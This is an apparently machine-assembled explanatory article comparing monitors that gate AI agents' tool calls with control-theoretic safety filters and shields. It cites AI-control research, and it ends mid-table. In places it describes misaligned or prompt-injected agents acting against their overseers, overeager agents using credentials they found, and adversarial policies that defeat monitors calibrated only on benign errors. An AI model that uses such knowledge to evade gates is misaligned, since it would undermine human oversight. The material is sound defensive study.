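# Monitors that gate AI agents' actions, compared with control-theoretic safety filters

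## Gates on an agent's actions and how they resemble safety filters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal step by step. The model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, writes one action, receives the result and writes the next. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as send an email, edit a file, run a command or move money. Some of them are irreversible, so many developers check requests before they are executed. Control engineers have long used the same kind of check, called a safety filter, on robots, cars and drones. For some machines, they can prove that the filtered system never fails, whatever its main controller proposes. Whether a similar proof is possible for AI agents depends on how closely the checks resemble safety filters and on what can be assumed about the agent's model.

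### From proposal to effect

A gate checks an AI agent's proposed action before it takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of such checks, describes an assistant that has one tool for sending email and another for transferring money. Suppose a user asks this assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for 300 euros. The model finds the invoice, copies the account number and writes a call to the transfer tool with that account and amount. The call is a line of text that the software around the model still has to parse and pass to the bank, and the gate checks it before the bank receives it. As Ray defines it, the gate takes in the proposed call, the history of actions that have already had an effect, and the scores of any judge that has looked at the call. It then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. The receipt or notice of refusal is added to the text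 the model uses to work out its next step.

Whether a call is allowed can depend on earlier events as well as on the call itself. One of Ray's example rules caps the total that the assistant may send to any one recipient in a day. With a cap of 1,000 euros and 800 already sent, a transfer of 300 breaks the rule, though the same transfer would have been allowed before the earlier payments. Another rule forbids all sending once the user has revoked access. A counter is enough to check the first rule and a flag the second. Ray's remaining rule forbids sending email that contains personal data to anyone outside an approved list. This rule is harder to check because someone or something has to judge what the email contains, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

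Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe the same loop in control-engineering terms. The model is a feedback controller, a rule that reads the state of a system and picks the next input, and the accounts, files and servers are the plant, the system being controlled. A wired payment puts the plant in a state that no later action can leave, so the gate has to act before the payment is sent. They add that the controller is opaque and its owner replaces it within months, so a safety argument about a particular model quickly goes out of date, while an argument about the gate might last longer. In what follows, "policy" means whatever chooses the next action, whether a language model, a person or a few lines of code.

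### The three parts of a safety filter

A safety filter starts from a failure set, the states that the system must never reach, such as a car off the highway or a drone on the ground. Checking that the system is not in the failure set now is not enough to keep it out later. A drone flying at a wall too fast to turn has not hit anything yet, but no command can save it. Engineers therefore look for a safe set, which contains only states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever.

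*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings many such methods under one definition, divides the filter into three parts. The fallback policy is a controller whose only objective is safety. The monitor checks a proposed action and approves it only if the system has not already failed and the fallback policy could still prevent failure afterwards under every disturbance the designer has allowed for, such as wind, worn motors or errors in the model. The intervention rule lets approved actions through and replaces rejected ones.

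Write $\Delta(x,u)$ for the monitor's value when the system is in state $x$ and the policy proposes action $u$, with zero or more meaning approval. Write $\pi^s(x)$ for the fallback policy's action and $\phi(x,u)$ for the action that the filter finally sends to the machine. The three parts form a safety filter if

$$\Delta(x,\pi^s(x)) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta(x,\phi(x,u)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } u.$$

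Whenever the fallback action would pass the monitor, the action the filter outputs also passes, regardless of what the policy proposed. Hsu and colleagues derive from this that the system stays safe for all time under every policy, provided that the fallback passes at the start.

One example is a robot that moves through a static building it has not mapped, with braking as its fallback policy. The monitor rejects any movement after which the robot could no longer come to a full stop inside the space already known to be free, and the intervention rule replaces a rejected movement with braking. The filter preserves the option of braking, but the robot may finish its errand without the filter ever applying the brake. Such a monitor always tests whether the fallback would still work, so without a fallback policy it has nothing definite to test.

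*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to agents built on language models. For a shopping assistant, the paper suggests, the failure set could be every bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living, so failure depends on the state of the world, not the wording of the agent's output. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent had to get a shopping cart under a budget of 50 dollars before checkout and could remove at most five items. Removing a cheap item looks harmless but uses up one of the five removals, and after enough of these, no further removals can bring the total under 50 dollars. The cart has then left the safe set, although the failure occurs only at checkout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, failed this way in the run the paper illustrates.

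### Four gates for AI agents

Much of the thinking about gates for AI agents comes from AI control, a field that studies how people can safely get useful work from a model that may work against them. Researchers in this field call a policy trusted if they assume it does not work against its overseers, and untrusted otherwise. Ray summarizes the basic arrangement as a trusted monitor, with a threshold and a budget, overseeing an untrusted model.

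Four kinds of gate recur. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model scores each proposed action, and high-scoring actions go to review. In defer-to-trusted, a trusted model's action replaces a flagged one. In resampling, the gate rejects a flagged action and samples another from the same policy. In a permission gate, an action takes effect only after a person or a classifier approves it.

Permission gates are the type that most users of coding agents have encountered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier gives the approval instead, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that several subscription plans have switched to that mode. Working systems also mix the types. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026)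 presents a monitor that combines a permission gate with a form of resampling. The monitor reads an agent's plan, including notes on which steps are irreversible, and then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or sends it back for revision.

| Arrangement | Monitor | Fallback policy | Intervention rule | Part left weak or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Tests whether the fallback could still avoid failure after the action | A controller that aims only at safety | Pass, adjust or replace | None by definition, though all three are hard to build for complex systems |
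| Trusted monitoring | A trusted model's score | Whatever the reviewer decides | High scores go to review | Fallback: undefined until the reviewer acts |
| Defer-to-trusted | Any test that flags actions, such as a trusted model's score | The trusted model's own action | Replace what the monitor flags | Fallback: well-meaning by assumption, with no proof that it keeps the system safe |
| Resampling | Any test that flags actions | A new proposal from the same policy | Refuse and ask again | Fallback: supplied by the very policy under suspicion |
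| Permission gate | A person or a classifier | Usually none beyond doing nothing | No effect without approval | Monitor: depends on attention or accuracy; fallback: doing nothing may not be safe |

Gates on an agent's actions resemble safety filters least in their fallback policies. Pandya and colleagues object that existing guardrails for language models typically detect danger but do not prescribe what should follow. The usual response is refusal, which has consequences of its own. A self-driving car approaching an obstacle at speed is still in danger if its agent declines to steer. The consequences are milder with payments, but if an agent cancels an old insurance policy and is then refused when it tries to pay for the new one, its user is left uninsured.

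Some applications have a safe way to stop. Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always take an action called HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the episode without harm. Where this assumption holds, refusal is a proper fallback policy, and the safe set includes every state in which the harm has not yet occurred. It holds for the daily cap on transfers, since an assistant that sends nothing more today cannot exceed the cap, but not for the shopping cart, where the total stays over budget unless somebody acts.

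The monitors also differ from those in safety filters. A filter's monitor checks whether a rescue will still be possible after the action. A trusted model that scores a tool call usually judges something vaguer, such as how dangerous or suspicious the call looks given what came before. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that runtime monitors offer the best mix of practicality and demonstrated improvement in safety, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a short stretch ahead. Such a monitor could approve every removal from the shopping cart and still leave the cart over budget.

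### Nudging a command and refusing a call

Machines take continuous commands, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, so a filter can change a command slightly. One common method uses a control barrier function, which depends on the state and is zero or positive throughout a safe set. At each instant the filter chooses the command $u$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-u_{\text{task}}\rVert^2$, where $u_{\text{task}}$ is the policy's command, subject to a limit on how fast the barrier function may fall. If the policy outputs ten degrees of steering and the limit permits at most six, the filter sends six. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead blends the proposed action $a$ with an action $a_{\text{safe}}$ from a safe controller. The executed action is $(1-\lambda)a+\lambda a_{\text{safe}}$, where the weight $\lambda$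 moves from 0 toward 1 as the risk grows.

Blending two actions works only if the actions between them are valid, as Cao and colleagues assume for the commands they work with. Tool calls don't meet this condition. The number halfway between two account numbers, for example, would identify an unrelated account or none. In their survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort filters for learning systems into three types. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one; replacement swaps it for a safe action from another source, such as a failsafe controller or a human; and masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. They point out that projection requires a measure of distance between actions, and that discrete actions may not have a sensible one.

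Even when a gate can adjust a number, such as the amount of a transfer, a small change to it can have a large effect. With 200 euros left under the cap, a gate could reduce a payment of 300 euros to 200, but a supplier who receives two thirds of an invoice may treat it as unpaid. It is therefore safer to treat the reduced payment as a different call that the gate has substituted. Apart from limiting in advance what a policy can propose, a gate over tool calls can only pass a call, refuse it or replace it.

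This need not make it less safe. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three kinds of method kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Those tasks are very different from office software, so the result shows only that replacement is not inherently a poor substitute for projection. Discrete actions do rule out small corrections, so an overcautious gate leaves an invoice unpaid, whereas a slightly overcautious filter only makes a car steer a little wide.

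### Policies that err and policies that work against the gate

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might propose a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, for example finishing a job with a credential it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource it thought was its own. Text planted in a web page or file may hijack it (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

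Overeager and mistaken agents are erring policies, which sometimes propose unsafe actions but do not take the monitor into account when choosing them. A misaligned model may be an adversarial policy, which is one that may choose its actions to cause harm and avoid being flagged. Prompt injection can turn a well-meaning agent into an adversarial policy for the rest of the session, because whoever planted the instructions may have taken the monitor into account. Since the definition covers what a policy may do, one can treat a policy as adversarial, and so not rely on its good behaviour, without believing that it is hostile.

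Anthropic argues that the defence against all four threats is the same, which is to block the action. This is correct for the intervention rule but not for the monitor. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. A miss rate (the share of unsafe actions that get through) measured on such examples applies to a policy that makes mistakes. Ray proves a bound on how far the risk can rise when an adversary influences what the judge sees, and concludes that calibration on benign errors does not automatically carry over to that setting.

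An experiment by Baheri and Wei shows that a filter certified as safe for one agent can fail with another. In a simulated file system, an agent had to make an authorised change to production files after obtaining confirmation, within ten tool calls. The researchers logged 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never took a harmful route, and built several filters from these logs. One filter was certified only for that agent. It forbade nothing and certified zero risk, which was accurate for the scripted agent, but an adversarial controller behind the same filter caused harm with probability 1. Another filter had to cover every controller, so it treated actions absent from the logs as unknown and blocked those that could lead to harm. It forbade 4.2 per cent of the possible combinations of state and action, and reduced the adversary's risk of causing harm to zero. The scripted agent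 succeeded in 99 per cent of runs behind either filter.

So both filters looked equally good as long as the policy behaved as it had in the logs. The stronger certificate also has conditions. The main one is that a short list of true-or-false facts about the environment captures everything that affects what happens next, which is much easier to achieve in a ten-step simulation than in a company's accounts department. But the certificate assumes nothing about the policy's goals. For each of the four gates, the question is which guarantees also hold regardless of the policy's goals, and which hold only while the policy's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor.

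## Why an exact safety filter works for any policy

An account holds 100 euros. A bill of 30 is due tomorrow, no income will arrive before then, and the balance must never go below zero. An assistant with access to the account proposes a purchase of 80. This would leave a balance of 20 today, which is allowed, but tomorrow's bill would then take the balance to minus 10, and the assistant could do nothing to prevent that. A gate that checks only the balance after the next action would approve the purchase. A safety filter would block it and approve any purchase up to 70.

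The filter works for every assistant, including one that is trying to overdraw the account. The proof takes only a few lines, but it depends on an exact definition of "safe".

### The safe set and the constraint set

Hsu and colleagues describe the system that the filter protects by one equation:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, meaning everything about the system that matters for what happens next, and $u_k$ is the action. The disturbance $d_k$ is whatever the designer cannot predict, beyond assuming that it belongs to some set $D$. For the account, the state is the balance and whether the bill is still outstanding, and the action is the amount spent. There is no disturbance if the bill is certain to be 30, but if it might be anything from 25 to 45, its amount is the disturbance and $D$ is that range.

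The states outside the failure set form the constraint set. A balance of 20 with the bill outstanding is in the constraint set, since nothing has gone wrong yet, but it is not in the safe set. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) treat the gap between these two sets as the basic problem of safety-critical control. In one of their examples, a chatbot helping a child prepare food recommends "a bowl" without saying that it must be microwave-safe. The advice does no harm when the child reads it, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave.

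Safety is a requirement on every future step, and a gate cannot check infinitely many steps one by one. Control engineers replace the requirement with a property that involves only one step. A set of states $\Omega$ is robustly controlled-invariant if

$$\text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ there is an action } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,d) \in \Omega \text{ for every } d \in D.$$

A safe set contains no failure states, and from every state in it, at least one action keeps the system in the set whatever the disturbance. The system can therefore remain in the set indefinitely if such an action is taken at every step.

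Small safe sets are easy to find, but staying in one can keep a system from doing its job. A robot standing still in an empty room is in a safe set but does no work. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A designer wants the largest safe set, and there is always exactly one. From any state in a safe set, some action keeps the system in that set, and therefore in the union of all safe sets, so the union is itself a safe set. This maximal safe set, written $\Omega^*$, contains every state from which some policy can guarantee safety forever. For the account, it consists of balances of at least 30 while the bill is outstanding and at least zero afterwards.

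### The perfect filter and its proof

For each state $x$, let $U^s(x)$ be the set of actions that keep the next state in the maximal safe set under every disturbance:

$$U^s(x) = \{\,u : f(x,u,d) \in \Omega^* \text{ for every } d \in D\,\}.$$

The perfect filter lets an action through if it belongs to $U^s(x)$ and otherwise substitutes one that does. With 100 in the account, $U^s$ contains the purchases from 0 to 70. Hsu and colleagues state as a proposition that this filter keeps the system out of the failure set forever, and that the rest of the problem can then be solved without considering safety.

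The proof is by induction. Suppose the system starts in $\Omega^*$ and is still there at step $k$. Because $\Omega^*$ is robustly controlled-invariant, at least one action keeps the next state inside it under every disturbance, so the set $U^s(x_k)$ of such actions is not empty. The filter's output belongs to $U^s(x_k)$, either because the policy proposed such an action or because the filter substituted one. The state at step $k+1$ is therefore also in $\Omega^*$, whichever disturbance occurs. The same argument applies at every later step. Since $\Omega^*$ contains no failure states, the system never fails.

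The filter also blocks no more actions than necessary. If an action is outside $U^s(x)$, some disturbance in $D$ would take the system out of $\Omega^*$, and outside that set no policy can guarantee safety.

For this reason, the filter need not reduce performance. According to the proposition, the best policy for the filtered system, chosen without regard to safety, performs as well as the best policy that meets the safety requirement without a filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves a corresponding result for policies that learn by trial and error. With an idealised filter that blocks only unsafe actions, learning behind the filter reaches the same long-run performance as learning under hard safety constraints. In the paper's simulated benchmarks, filtered learners had no safety violations and performed at least as well as the baselines.

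### Measuring the distance to failure

To run the filter, a designer needs a way to tell whether a state is in $\Omega^*$. One method starts from a margin function $g(x)$, which is negative in the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere. For a drone it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for the account it is the balance. The safety value function $V(x)$ is then the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in $x$, the controller does its best to stay safe and the disturbance does its worst. In other words, it is the best achievable closest approach to failure. It satisfies

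$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d \in D} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

The closest approach happens either now, with margin $g(x)$, or later, with a margin equal to the value of the next state. The maximal safe set is the set of states where $V(x) \ge 0$.

The assistant's safest action is to spend nothing, so while the bill is outstanding, a balance of $b$ has the value $b-30$. The opening balance of 100 has the value 70, and a purchase of $p$ lowers this to $70-p$. A purchase of 70 lowers the value to zero and is still safe, but a purchase of 80 lowers it to minus 10, meaning the account will be overdrawn by 10 tomorrow.

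Hsu and colleagues build a switching rule on the value function:

$$\phi(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \min_{d \in D} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge 0,\\ \pi^*(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fallback $\pi^*(x)$ is the action with the highest worst-case value. The check covers only the next step, like the naive check on the balance, but $V$ already reflects everything that could follow.

The value function comes from the theory of pursuit games, which Rufus Isaacs pioneered at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Isaacs showed that one can determine whether a pursuer catches an evader by computing how close the pursuer can get. Here the pursuer is the disturbance, which pushes the system toward failure, and the evader is the controller. A computer solves the game backwards, starting with $V=g$ at the end of a finite horizon and applying the equation one step earlier each time, usually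 until the values stop changing.

This calculation takes a lot of computation for machines whose states vary continuously, because a computer has to store values on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the maximal safe set of a simulated car on a race track, with five variables for its position, heading, speed and turn rate. At higher speeds the safe region shrinks away from the edge of the track, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. For systems with many variables, the tutorial recommends learned approximations, which other researchers have also tried for language-model agents. If a filter relies only on a neural network's estimate of $V$, the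 proof no longer applies, because the estimate may be positive where the true value is negative.

### The general theorem

A designer who cannot compute $\Omega^*$ can still get a full guarantee from a smaller safe set. The designer starts with an existing fallback policy, such as braking, and defines $\Omega^s$ as the set of states from which that policy avoids failure forever. The monitor is valid, by the test in the previous section, if every action it approves leads to a state in $\Omega^s$. It has to be exact in the sense that it must never approve an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones.

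A filter with a valid monitor keeps the system safe under every policy if the fallback passes the monitor's check at the start. This is Hsu and colleagues' safety filter theorem, from which they derive the guarantees of several well-known methods, including the switching rule above and control barrier functions.

For a filter that replaces every rejected action with the fallback's action, the proof is the earlier induction with $\Omega^s$ in place of $\Omega^*$. An approved action leads to a state in $\Omega^s$ because the monitor is valid, and the fallback's action keeps the system in $\Omega^s$ by definition. Filters that intervene in other ways also need every approved action to lead to a state where the monitor would approve the fallback, a condition that Borquez and Fisac (2026) make explicit in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*. Without this condition,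 an overcautious monitor might reject every action in the new state, including the fallback's, and the definition of a filter does not cover that case.

Model predictive shielding, a widely used design, applies the theorem through simulation. Before each action, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by several steps of the fallback policy. It approves the action only if the simulated system avoids failure and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. A robust version handles disturbances by tracking the whole set of states the system might reach.

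With this design, a poor fallback makes the filter more restrictive but no less safe. Suppose a subscription of 15 euros will renew tomorrow, when the bill is also due. The filter prevents an overdraft with either of two fallbacks. If the fallback only stops buying things, the subscription still renews, so the filter can approve purchases only up to 55 euros. If the fallback can also cancel the subscription in time, the limit goes back up to 70 euros.

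### Shields for systems with finitely many states

Computer scientists arrived at the same construction while studying software and circuits, where states are usually discrete. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to protect hardware that is too complex to verify. Its example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may use sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate rules for traffic flow, but only three requirements are critical. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield is a small circuit that enforces these requirements by correcting the controller's output before it reaches the lights.

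The shield doesn't depend on how the controller works, so, as Bloem and colleagues point out, it can guard third-party components whose source code the buyer may not have. They expect violations to be occasional, and the shield relies on this to interfere as little as possible. After a violation, it has a limited number of steps to return to the controller's own output. If a second violation occurs during those steps, the shield keeps enforcing the critical requirements but stops trying to stay close to the controller's output. The lights therefore remain safe even if the controller misbehaves constantly, but the controller loses influence over them.

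Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They compute the shield by solving a game in which the environment chooses what the agent observes and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never enters a forbidden state. The states from which it can always win form the winning region, which is the same as the maximal safe set. The standard algorithm starts with all permitted states and removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set. Each removal may make other states unsafe, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. In the account example, it first removes negative balances, then balances under 30 with the bill outstanding.

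The worked example is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, while between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank could take in 6 litres and overflow before the valve may close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, few enough to solve exactly.

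The shield needs a model of the environment, which can be crude. The model must include everything the real environment might do, and it may include things the environment never does. These extra possibilities make the shield more cautious than necessary but don't make it unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the model, the shield blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won by the system, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

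### Every disturbance, or most of them

The guarantees so far are robust, which means that they hold for every disturbance in $D$. A probabilistic guarantee starts instead from a distribution over disturbances, and requires that

$$P(\text{the system never fails}) \ge 1-\delta$$

for some small $\delta$. Suppose that the bill is 30 with a probability of 99 per cent and 45 with a probability of 1 per cent. A robust filter has to allow for the larger bill and approves purchases up to 55. A filter with $\delta = 0.01$ can approve purchases up to 70 and accept an overdraft in one case out of a hundred.

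Hsu and colleagues think probabilistic guarantees are appropriate when uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are more doubtful about self-driving cars, because many serious hazards are so rare that a statistical assessment may miss them. Robust guarantees, however, require a bound on the disturbance, and some disturbances are unbounded. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) gives this as one reason for studying sets in which a controller can keep the system with a given probability.

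Small per-step risks are harder to justify over long periods of operation. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) notes that under unbounded noise, risk can accumulate even if every step is safe with high probability. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, under a mild condition on the disturbance, some starting state has a positive chance, however small, of staying safe forever if and only if the permitted region contains a robustly invariant set, a set of states from which safety is certain.

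Allowing some probability of failure also makes it harder to filter an unknown policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) compares two properties of shields. A shield is safe if every policy behind it meets the safety requirement, and it is maximally permissive if it never interferes with a policy that already meets the requirement. When the requirement is zero risk, a classical shield has both properties. The paper shows that for every permitted failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system for which no shield has both.

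A version of their example with purchases shows why. A coin toss decides whether the assistant deals with shop A or shop B. Each shop offers a sensible purchase and a ruinous one that would overdraw the user's account, and the user accepts at most a one-half probability of an overdraft. An assistant that would make the ruinous purchase at only one of the shops meets this requirement, but one that would make it at both overdraws the account every time. If the coin toss selects shop A and the assistant proposes the ruinous purchase, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the assistant would have done at shop B, which the shield cannot observe.

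The shield's designer has to settle the question in advance. One option is to permit the ruinous purchase at shop A and never at shop B, which is safe for every assistant but interferes with one that would have made the purchase only at shop B. Heck and colleagues also define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield did not observe it. This shield never interferes with a policy that meets the requirement. But in the example it permits both ruinous purchases, and the worst assistant overdraws the account every time. So a probabilistic filter can still protect against any policy, but the designer has to make it less permissive. Otherwise, the designer has to assume something about how the policy behaves where the filter doesn't observe it, and an adversarial policy need not behave that way.

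### What the proof assumes

The robust proof rests on six assumptions. Each of them could fail for the account without any ill will.

| Assumption | Its role in the proof | How it could fail for the account |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts in the safe set | The induction begins there | The balance is already 20 when the filter starts work |
| The model is correct | The next state is safe only for the disturbances in $D$ | The bill is 45 and the model allowed for 30 |
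| The filter has the true state | The check applies to the state it receives | A card payment of 20 does not yet show in the balance |
| The monitor is valid | Every approved action has to keep the system in the safe set | The monitor reads a price of 80 as 8 |
| The fallback is available | A rejected action needs a safe replacement | The fallback has to cancel a subscription, and the cancellation page is down |
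| Every action passes through the filter | The induction covers only actions that the filter sends out | A second card draws on the same account |

A designer can weaken some of these assumptions by accepting a more cautious filter. If the filter does not have the exact state, it can treat every state consistent with its observations as possible. If the true balance could be anywhere between 80 and 100, for example, the filter would approve purchases only up to 50. The designer can also enlarge $D$ to cover more surprises, but the safe set shrinks as $D$ grows. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model in which the next state can be anything. This model is never wrong, but it leaves no safe states, because failure might follow any action.

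Engineers call the conditions under which a guarantee applies the operational design domain. Borquez and Fisac used a simulated race car to test what happens outside that domain. The driving policy had been trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and they tested it on harder tracks with sharp corners, including some right-hand ones. The car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter. It never crashed with a filter whose model matched the simulator, whether the filter was permissive or conservative. The researchers then lowered the friction of the road without changing the filter's model. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive filter. It completed every lap with the conservative filter, although its laps with that filter had been about a second slower on the normal road.

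These are preliminary results from one simulator, but they fit the theory. Extra caution adds no safety while the model is correct, but the extra margin is the car's only protection once the model is wrong. Borquez and Fisac also tested a filter that becomes more cautious when the surroundings look unfamiliar to the policy, and the car completed every lap with that filter too. Outside the operational design domain, however, this filter depends on the policy being more likely to act unsafely where its confidence is low. That may be true of a policy that makes mistakes, but an adversarial policy could be fully confident and still propose the most harmful action available.

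None of the six assumptions concerns the policy's motives. The proof doesn't need such an assumption because the policy affects the system only by proposing an action $u$, and the induction covers every possible $u$. The filter refuses the purchase of 80 because of the balance it would leave, whether the assistant misread the price, followed instructions planted in a web page or set out to overdraw the account. Even an assistant with complete knowledge of the filter can only choose among actions that the proof already covers. The guarantee also holds if the assistant colludes with whoever controls the disturbance, such as a supplier who picks the most damaging bill in $D$, because the robust proof covers every combination of action and disturbance.

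The assistant's motives still matter for everything outside the failure set. A hostile assistant can spend 70 euros on something useless, and the filter will approve the purchase because the bill remains payable. The assistant can also keep the system at the edge of the safe set, leaving no margin if the bill turns out to be 31 euros. The proof also takes the six assumptions as given, but an agent with broad access to a computer may be able to make some of them false.

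## Which rules a gate can enforce

Even a gate whose monitor never errs about a proposed action cannot enforce every rule. It can keep an assistant from sending a supplier more than 1,000 euros in a day, but it cannot ensure that every payment is eventually confirmed. Computer scientists explained most of the difference between enforceable and unenforceable rules while studying operating systems and firewalls, long before anyone built agents from language models.

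### Safety and liveness

A run is the sequence of actions that take effect, and it may be finite or go on forever. A rule divides the possible runs into permitted and forbidden ones. (Security researchers call such a rule a "policy", which is a different use of the word from the one here.)

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of actions, after which nothing can repair the violation. The daily cap is a safety property because once the assistant has sent 1,100 euros, no later action can change that. A rule is a liveness property if every finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property because the confirmation could still come later. Many rules combine the two, such as "eventually pay the invoice, and never exceed the cap".

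A failure set, as used in safety filters, contains states rather than runs. A rule about runs, like the cap, can still be expressed as a failure set if the state includes enough of the history. If the state records how much the assistant has sent today, the cap's failure set is every state in which that amount is above 1,000.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system controls on file access work this way. The paper proves that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism observes only the current run, so whether a run is allowed must depend on that run alone. It also cannot observe future steps, so it has to stop a run that currently breaks the rule even if a later step would have fixed the violation, because the program might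 end before that step. Finally, it has to reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

To enforce a rule, the mechanism tracks the relevant part of the program's history. The rule "send no messages after reading a file" needs only two states. The mechanism starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state has no permitted step for sending a message, so the mechanism stops the program if it tries to send one. Several such mechanisms running side by side enforce all their rules.

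These mechanisms also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose that no user may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is detectable as soon as the 60 seconds have passed. The mechanism cannot prevent the violation, however, because it can stop the program but not the clock. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, stopping the program does prevent a violation.

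The bill in the account example is like the clock, because it comes due no matter what the gate blocks. A safety filter prepares for such events by keeping the system in the safe set.

### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than stop the program can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back a payment, let the program continue as if the payment had gone through, and release it when the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never takes effect.

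Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves unchanged any run that already obeys the rule. A monitor that blocked everything would be sound for any rule that permits doing nothing, but it would not be transparent.

Edit automata can meet both requirements for the rules that the paper calls renewal properties, if the rule permits doing nothing and a computer can check it on any finite run. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes satisfy it. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The monitor holds actions back until the run so far satisfies the rule, then releases them.

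This method fails when obligations overlap. One of the paper's examples is a program that has to close every resource it opens, such as a file. If the program always opens another file before it closes the previous one, the files are never all closed at once, so the monitor can never release the actions. The same would happen with payments if each needed its own confirmation and the assistant always made the next payment before the previous confirmation arrived.

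A bigger obstacle for AI agents is that many of their actions require a response from other people and systems. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, it cannot hold back a payment until the supplier confirms receipt, because the supplier will not confirm money that has not arrived.

### Gates before irreversible actions

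In a July 2026 preprint, Ray assumes that a gate cannot delay actions, that allowed actions are permanent, and that blocked actions have no effect on the outside world. Under these assumptions, Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes, the finite runs that have not broken the rule. To recognise them, the gate has to work out from past actions and the monitor's answers whether the next action would break the rule.

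One half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the run and refuses exactly those actions that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. The guarantee holds for every sequence of proposed actions, so, as with an exact safety filter, it does not depend on the policy's motives.

For the other half, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then the rule forbids some infinite run even though every prefix of that run could be extended to a permitted one. At each step, the history so far could have come from an agent that follows the rule, so transparency requires the gate to allow the next action. The gate therefore allows every action, and the forbidden run takes effect. Ray shows that the same argument applies to gates that can substitute actions and to gates that decide partly at random.

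The daily cap is a rule that a gate can enforce. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and each day. If it has already let through $s$ euros to a recipient that day, it allows a further transfer of $v$ only if

$$s + v \le c,$$

where $c$ is the cap. In the following run, $c$ is 1,000 euros and the assistant pays suppliers A and B.

| Day | Proposed transfer | Already sent to this supplier today | Total if allowed | Decision |
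|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 500 to A | 0 | 500 | Allow |
| Monday | 300 to A | 500 | 800 | Allow |
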